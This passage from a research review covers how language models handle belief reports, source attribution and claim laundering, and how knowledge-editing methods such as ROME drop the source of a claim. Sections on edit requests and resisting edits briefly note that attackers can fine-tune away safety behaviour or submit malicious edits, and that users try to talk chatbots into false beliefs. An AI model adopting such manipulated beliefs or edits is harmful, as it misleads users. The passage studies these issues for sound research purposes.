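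A later version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy on first-person beliefs was 98.2 percent when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The models did much better on false beliefs when the believer was someone else. Newer models scored 95 percent in the third person and 62.6 percent in the first, while older models scored 79 and 52.5 percent.

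The third-person result is more relevant to a claim such as Ptolemy's. It suggests that the newer models could usually keep a false claim separate from the fact that someone believed it, at least when the prompt stated the belief. The mistakes about users' own beliefs may have a different cause.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for that cause by testing ten open-weight models on the first-person task with 18 expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

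In about 43 percent of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true, which was not what they had been asked. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25.1 percent of the time after such checking and 75.8 percent of the time otherwise. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims with verbs such as "believe" and "think" rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 percent.

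An instruction can't supply an ability that a model lacks, so much of the failure must come from confusion about the task. The instruction did not eliminate every error, however. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models or beliefs held by third parties.

A reported belief may also change what a model says about the world. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed the same false claims in 19 ways, including an appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London") and a belief report ("My brother believes the capital of France is London"). They then asked the model whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is, and counted it as following the prompt only if it accepted London and rejected Paris. They excluded facts the model did not already know.

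Across the 16 models in the analysis, appeals to authority were significantly better than average at persuading the models to change their answers, and reports of a mistaken belief were significantly worse. By Vitali and Pasqual's rule, neither attribution is enough to justify accepting the claim.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the verb from the effect of the source. An almanac is a better authority on capitals than somebody's brother, so the models may have responded to that difference rather than to the word "believes". Style also had a strong effect. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and sentences in the tone people use with small children were among the most persuasive, although neither offers any evidence.

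The verb does seem to matter in a related task. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports on 41 open-weight models that had to infer what a character believes. They were more likely to attribute a false belief when the text said "John thinks" than when it described John looking somewhere. People showed the same bias to a similar degree, so the models could have learned it from how people use "thinks".

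### First-hand and relayed reports

A reputable source may only be repeating someone else. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice when several sources depend on one weak origin. In one example, several web pages date the fictional Veramoor to 1204, but their citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing.

In a simpler first task, a witness tells one person about an event, that person tells another, and so on for up to six steps. The model has to label each person's knowledge as direct observation, first-hand testimony or hearsay. Four of twelve models made no mistakes, while five called some hearsay first-hand testimony. A plain list of who told whom didn't always help. At the sixth step, GPT-4o's accuracy was 100 percent with ordinary sentences but 25 percent with the list.

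In the main test, each model read five pages and answered a question about an invented claim. Jiao and colleagues call it laundering when the model presents a claim with one weak origin as established fact. Seven models did this in 29 to 96 percent of cases, with GPT-4o-mini the worst. Five others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did it in at most 5 percent. Those five also accepted 79 to 100 percent of similar claims backed by independent primary records, so they were not simply refusing to commit themselves.

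A model could pass this test by noticing that the forum post admits to guessing, without tracing any citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only which pages cited which. The table shows how many claims out of 100 each model presented as established.

| Model | All pages depend on one origin | Pages rest on two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
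| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three of the twelve models in the table responded strongly to the citations. Sonnet and Haiku had rarely laundered claims in the main test, but they must have relied mostly on the wording of the original page. Among the six models that laundered the most, 79 percent of the answers that presented a claim as established appealed to agreement between sources. As with the repeated tables, the models seem to have counted copies as extra evidence.

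In many AI systems, one model reads the pages and another writes the answer from its notes. Jiao and colleagues found that a correct judgement about a source can be lost at this step. When they asked GPT-4o directly, it classified 97 of 100 claims as weak or circular. When it had to answer without the pages, using its own written summary, which repeated the claims but left out this qualifier, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Adding its own classification to the summary reduced that number to 3.

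The repair also worked across models. Claude Opus classified each claim, and four cheaper OpenAI models received a summary with that classification attached. They presented none of the weak claims as established and accepted all of the well-supported ones. The classification worked as well in a fixed English sentence as in a structured data field. When the models received free prose that had to explain the basis of the claim, they still avoided presenting weak claims as established but accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported claims.

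This method depends on correct classification, because the answering models follow whatever label they receive. Jiao and colleagues showed this with a deliberately weak classifier that mistook some circular claims for independent ones. The four models presented these mislabeled claims as established in 159 of 164 answers.

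## What a knowledge edit does with the source of a claim

A label in a prompt helps only in conversations that include it. To correct a model everywhere, developers can use knowledge editing, which changes what a model says about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Most editing methods take a bare triple (subject, relation, object), so a developer has to remove the source from a claim before editing.

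### The edit request and its tests

An edit replaces the object of a triple with a new one, o*:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

A knowledge edit replaces the object in a (subject, relation, object) triple, so that (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara) becomes (Gazi University, headquarters, Glasgow). The developer supplies the new answer and a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes the aim of ROME, an influential editing method, as raising p(o* | s, r), the probability of the new object given the subject and relation, while limiting side effects. If the claim came from an asserter a, the relevant quantity would be p(o* | s, r, a), but the developer's request doesn't include the asserter.

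Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, define the three tests that researchers originally applied to an edited model:

- Reliability. The model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Generality. It also gives the new answer to reworded versions of that prompt.
- Locality. Its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

The Gazi University example comes from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 made-up edits that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced along with ROME. The record contains the prompt, the university's name, the old and new cities, and Wikidata's codes for the relation and the cities. It also has two paraphrases, ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, and ten openings for longer texts, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded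 by". Wikidata statements can have references and qualifiers, but this record has neither, and it has no field for who says that the university is in Glasgow.

The other standard dataset, zsRE, has a field called "src", but this holds the question, for example "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" The remaining fields give the subject, a rewording of the question, the answer, and an unrelated question with its own answer.

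The scoring leaves out sources too. CounterFact checks only whether the new object has become more probable than the old one, so "experts disagree" can never be the right answer. Two newer benchmarks, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, search the model's output for the expected words, and would accept them whether or not the model attributed the claim to a source. Pohl and colleagues found that this kind of search also accepts some wrong answers. For example, when one model wrote about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, its text contained the expected word, "Rome", but only as his birthplace.

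### A painting with two attributions

Suppose that Museum A credits an invented painting, *The Lamplighter*, to a master, while Museum B credits it to the master's pupil. Museum A then changes its mind and credits a later copyist. With its source, the change looks like this:

((*The Lamplighter*, painted by, the master), {(according to: Museum A)}) → ((*The Lamplighter*, painted by, the copyist), {(according to: Museum A)})

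A standard edit keeps only the triples and drops qualifiers such as the source. This isn't safe when a claim depends on who asserted it, and the table shows the consequences.

| Question | Answer before | Right answer afterwards | What the triple edit specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who painted it, according to Museum A? | The master | The copyist | The copyist |
| Who painted it, according to Museum B? | The pupil | The pupil | The copyist, with no exception for Museum B |
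| Whom did Museum A credit originally? | The master | The master | Nothing |
| Who painted it? | Disputed between master and pupil | Disputed between copyist and pupil | The copyist |

A real model might still connect Museum B with the pupil after the edit if it had learned that connection well enough, but the edit does nothing to protect the connection.

The edit could pass the standard tests of reliability, generality and locality even if the model now misreports Museum B's view. The reliability and generality tests check whether the model names the copyist when asked who painted *The Lamplighter*. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects that share the old answer, which here means other paintings by the master.

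If Museum A had come round to the pupil instead, the triple edit would have produced the right answers about both museums by luck. A test of sources therefore needs a third candidate. Write p for the model's probabilities before the edit and p′ for those afterwards. A good edit for a claim by asserter a would then meet three conditions:

- p′(o* | s, r, a) is high.
- p′(o | s, r, b) stays close to p(o | s, r, b) for every object o and every other asserter b.
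- p′(o* | s, r), the answer to the bare question, rises only as far as a's word justifies.

Researchers could score the first two by adding a few prompts to each CounterFact record. The third is harder, because the right amount depends on how reliable the asserter is and on what other evidence the model has.

### How ROME changes a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes a single matrix in the model. In each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, a small network called an MLP comes after attention and processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token's state into a longer list of numbers, and a matrix W turns that list into the output. Meng and colleagues treat the list as a key, k, and the output as a value, v. W then works like a memory in which Wk ≈ v for many stored pairs. (These differ from the keys and values that attention uses.)

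*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses causal tracing to choose where to edit. It adds noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, which damages the model's predictions, and then restores the model's internal states one at a time from an undamaged run. Restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token did a lot to recover the right answer, mostly through the MLPs. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* finds that causal tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

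An edit has three steps. First, ROME computes a key for the subject:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here xⱼ is a short random text placed before the subject s, and the function k reads the key at the subject's last token.

Second, ROME looks for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It does this by choosing the vector z that minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

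Here, p is the edit prompt and P_z gives the model's predictions when z replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The first term makes the new answer more likely. The second keeps predictions for a prompt p′, such as "Gazi University is a", close to the original ones, so that the model still treats Gazi University as a university.

Third, ROME writes the new pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

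The matrix C summarises the keys from ordinary Wikipedia text. Ŵ is the matrix that maps k* exactly to v* while disturbing the existing pairs least.

Multiplying Ŵ by any other key k shows when the edit takes effect:

Ŵk = Wk + β(k) · (v* − Wk*), where β(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit adds one fixed vector to the output, scaled by β, which measures how closely the current key resembles the stored key k*. β is 1 when the two keys are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

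This works well on CounterFact's tests. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100 percent of edit prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the share for which the correct answer was more probable fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 percent. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings "include the stunning Loch Lomond".

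### What ROME does with "according to"

An attribution can come before the subject, as in "According to Museum B, *The Lamplighter* was painted by". Attention lets the earlier words influence the key at the painting's name, so the key could in principle differ between museums. Meng and colleagues treat such differences as noise and average them out over random prefixes. They report using 50 prefixes of two to ten tokens in the main text, but 20 in an appendix, half with five tokens and half with ten. In the appendix, they explain that the key should account for the different contexts in which a subject can appear. Without any prefix, the overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

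"According to Museum B" is another prefix before the name. ROME's random prefixes need not contain an attribution, so ROME doesn't specifically train the model to ignore one. But it derives both the key and the value from averages over unrelated prefixes, which favours an edit that works whatever comes before the name.

Words after the subject can't affect the key, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. In "*The Lamplighter*, according to Museum B, was painted by", the museum's name comes after the painting's name, where the model computes the key. β at the painting's name is therefore the same whether the prompt names Museum A, Museum B or no museum.

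The later words can still influence the answer. The model uses the same key for questions about a painting's artist, location and age, and it uses the rest of the sentence to pick out the relevant property. A suitable v* might therefore make the model name the copyist only when the sentence mentions Museum A. But ROME's formula doesn't favor such a value, because it doesn't compare different asserters.

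Later research has tried to make edits even less sensitive to context. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the edit prompt. The similarity between the resulting key and the original fell from 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rewording the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally lowered it below 0.4. Yan and colleagues treated this as a defect and trained an extra module to make the keys match, which raised success on their robustness tests by up to 66.4 percentage points.

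Irrelevant text shouldn't change the key, but when a claim depends on who asserts it, a phrase like "According to Museum B" should. A robustness test that contains only irrelevant text can't show whether a module has also lost its sensitivity to the source.

A developer might avoid the problem by including the museum in the phrase that ROME treats as the subject. The subject doesn't have to be a name. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements and uses the last token of a phrase that describes an action. With the phrase "*The Lamplighter* in Museum A's catalogue", ROME would read the key after both names. The edit could then leave the model's answers about Museum B's catalogue unchanged, if the keys for the two catalogues differ enough. But it might also have little effect on questions about the painting that don't mention a catalogue.

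### Edits without context

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve open problems, including missing context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can consider who said so, what evidence they gave and what the conversation was about. An editing method usually receives only a prompt and an answer. The paper notes that "model editing datasets do not indicate the source of a requested belief update".

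Their standard for rational updating is Bayesian, which makes the importance of the source easy to see. When asserter a makes a claim, the odds that it is true should change like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(a makes the claim | it is true) / P(a makes the claim | it is false)

Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, that the copyist painted *The Lamplighter*. If Museum A is nine times as likely to name the copyist when he did paint it as when he didn't, then its naming him should raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the museum chooses names at random, the odds should not change. A standard edit is meant to make the copyist the model's answer in both cases.

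Hase and colleagues also built a test with exact Bayesian answers. They trained a language model from scratch on artificial sentences based on Wikidata, edited it, and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian model fitted to the same data. The edited model consistently diverged from the Bayesian one on related facts. The sentences contain only a subject, relation and object, so the experiment tests how an edit spreads to other facts rather than how much weight a claim's source deserves.

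An edit request also omits who is making it, so a museum curator and an attacker could submit the same triple. The edited weights may show that someone changed the model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple mathematical form of ROME's update to identify the edited layer, and the edited matrix to identify the relation. But the update consists only of one vector based on the subject's key and another based on the new value, and neither depends on who requested the edit.

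It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit should change. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that a language model has no single set of beliefs and instead imitates whichever author the context suggests. An edit that names the copyist doesn't specify whether to change the model's imitation of Museum A's curators, of Museum B's, or of everyone. If the edited model still names the pupil when it writes in the style of Museum B's catalogue, a test of generality could count that answer as a failure, even though it accurately reflects the catalogue.

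Training with human feedback pushes chatbots towards one fairly consistent and truthful view of the world, though nobody knows how far. Some researchers consider this training enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's inconsistency or its imitation of different authors.

Hase and colleagues see one hopeful sign in the experiment where a model learned more from definitions tagged as reliable than from those tagged as unreliable. If models already have some ability to weigh sources as they learn, new editing methods might be able to use it.

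### Accepting every edit or resisting some

A developer may have good reasons to want a model that accepts every edit. If people trust a new belief completely, the model should adopt it, even if it strongly conflicts with what the model has learned. Extreme edits also test whether a method works in the hardest cases. But Hase and colleagues point out that such edits are hard to score. For example, nobody can say whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock if the Moon were made of cheese.

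Developers also want models to resist some changes. Attackers can use extra training to remove a model's safety behaviour, and users sometimes try to talk a chatbot into false beliefs. A model might still resist after its weights have been altered, for example by expressing doubt about a claim it has just generated.

Measuring whether a model accepts edits and whether it resists false ones requires different tests. A model that rejects a false edit fails the first test but passes the second. Hase and colleagues criticise current evaluations for not specifying which behaviour is desired.

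Including the asserter would remove part of this conflict. A model could fully accept that Museum A now credits the copyist and still treat who painted *The Lamplighter* as an open question. It would still need a reason to trust the person who reports the museum's decision. Sometimes, though, a developer needs only a plain triple. If Museum A runs a chatbot for its visitors, it may reasonably want the chatbot to give the museum's view without mentioning Museum B.

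### Edits written as text

Several researchers have replaced the triple with a longer text, which could easily name a source. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses descriptions of events because a triple doesn't determine what else should change. For example, if an edit places one city near another in a different country, either city might have moved. In the paper's experiments, putting such an edit in the prompt made models less certain which country the city was in.

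The deduction anchor is the earlier knowledge that an edit must leave alone, and the editing boundary is everything that follows logically from the anchor and the edit together. In the museum case, the anchor includes "Museum B credits the pupil" but not "Museum A credits the master". An event description such as "Museum A announced today that it now credits the copyist" would make it fairly clear which of the two claims to keep.

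The source can still get lost. To use ROME and similar editors, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 split each event back into triples. Their own method, Self-Edit, trains the model to recite the event description before answering, so a museum named in the description would reappear with the answer, but they remove the recited text before scoring. They score how natural an answer is and how well it agrees with the edit, but not whether it names the right source. With one edit at a time, the agreement score for text completions on related questions was 0.51 with Self-Edit, 0.33 with ROME and 0.32 for the unedited model.

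Each edit in the benchmark also comes with a question that can't be answered from the event description, so the right answer is "I don't know". Self-Edit did poorly at identifying these questions, with F1 scores of about 0.3 out of 1. A model with the same weakness would probably name the copyist too confidently after Museum A's announcement.

*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the same update: a single curated triple, a paragraph of ordinary text, and triples that ChatGPT extracts from the paragraph. On real-world updates to GPT-J, ROME's accuracy was 99.6 percent with the curated triples and 2.3 percent with the extracted ones. This may be partly because ROME stores the two directions of a fact separately. For example, a curated triple links the United Kingdom to Rishi Sunak, while the triples extracted from his biography start with his name. IKE, which puts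 the new information in the prompt, reached 76.1 percent with paragraphs in its better setting.

The real-world records in AKEW include the start and end dates of each fact as qualifiers, which Wu and colleagues use to find the most recent change. Editing data can therefore keep qualifiers, but these records have no field for who asserted the fact. AKEW's paragraphs come from Wikipedia summaries or, for made-up facts, from ChatGPT. A paragraph could attribute its claim to someone, but the test measures only whether the model learned the fact.

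The method in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to an edit with a source. It presents each new fact in a short news story, written by Google's Gemini 3, with a publication, date and headline. In one story, the *Guardian*'s books section reports that Andrzej Sapkowski has admitted that T. S. Eliot wrote *The Witcher*.

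One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the story and answers questions that depend on the new fact. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story. Training minimises

D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q))

where c is the story, q the question, r the response, and θ and θ′ the weights of the teacher and the student. On a set of realistic updates, the student answered 93.8 percent of questions that required the new fact as an intermediate step. ROME managed only 3.0 percent, although it recalled the facts themselves 90.3 percent of the time.

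Some of the training answers name the publication. In one, the teacher's reasoning mentions "the recent news from TechCrunch" about Mozilla's move to San Francisco. The student learns to reproduce this reasoning, so it gets some practice at connecting the claim with TechCrunch. But the prompt also tells the teacher that the news "supersedes all your prior data on this topic", so the teacher has no reason to weigh TechCrunch against any other publication.

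Gao and colleagues measured whether the model recalled the new facts, preserved others and used the new facts in further reasoning. They did not report whether it could name the publication. They could add that question without changing the training, and could also give the model conflicting stories from two publications. Slocum and colleagues' experiments with synthetic documents suggest that the choice of publication might have little effect on what the model believes, though the model might still learn to report who said what.

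### Facts with more than two participants

*HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) stores facts outside the language model and leaves its weights unchanged. Each fact is stored as a single unit with any number of participants, so the source of a claim, such as a museum, could be one of them. An edit replaces the whole fact (f_old → f_new). To answer a question, the system retrieves relevant facts and adds them to the prompt.

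In their experiments, GPT-4o-mini reasoned less accurately when the store held ordinary triples instead of facts kept in one piece. With all the updates applied, the share of real-world questions for which it got every reasoning step right fell from 93.6 to 11.0 percent. For made-up updates, the share fell from 69.6 to 39.7 percent.

HyperPatch searches for old facts similar to a new one and compares their main phrases. If exactly one phrase differs and it isn't part of the subject, the new fact replaces the old one. If the subject differs, or if two phrases differ, the system keeps both facts. It ignores requests with larger differences. The system identifies the subject by position, and when a fact has three phrases, only the first counts as the subject.

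The table shows how these rules apply to the museums, assuming that the system extracts three phrases from each fact and finds the old fact in its search. *The Ferry* is another invented painting.

| Old fact | New fact | Result | Is this right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lamplighter*, the master, Museum A | *The Lamplighter*, the copyist, Museum A | Replace | Yes |
| *The Lamplighter*, the pupil, Museum B | *The Lamplighter*, the copyist, Museum A | Keep both | Yes |
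| *The Lamplighter*, the pupil, Museum B | *The Lamplighter*, the pupil, Museum A | Replace | No, Museum B's view disappears |
| Museum B, *The Lamplighter*, the pupil | Museum A, *The Lamplighter*, the pupil | Keep both | Yes |
| Museum A, *The Ferry*, the copyist | Museum A, *The Lamplighter*, the copyist | Replace | No, the attribution of *The Ferry* disappears |

When the museum comes last, the rules correctly handle Museum A changing its mind, but they can't store the same view from two museums. Putting the museum first fixes this, but then the rules can't store Museum A's attribution of two paintings to the same artist. A rule that treated the painting and the museum together as the subject would avoid both errors.

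Chan and colleagues did not encounter these cases because they tested HyperPatch only on MQuAKE, where an update replaces one object with another and includes no information about who made the claim. Even with better rules, the model would get the source from the prompt, and its parametric knowledge would not change.
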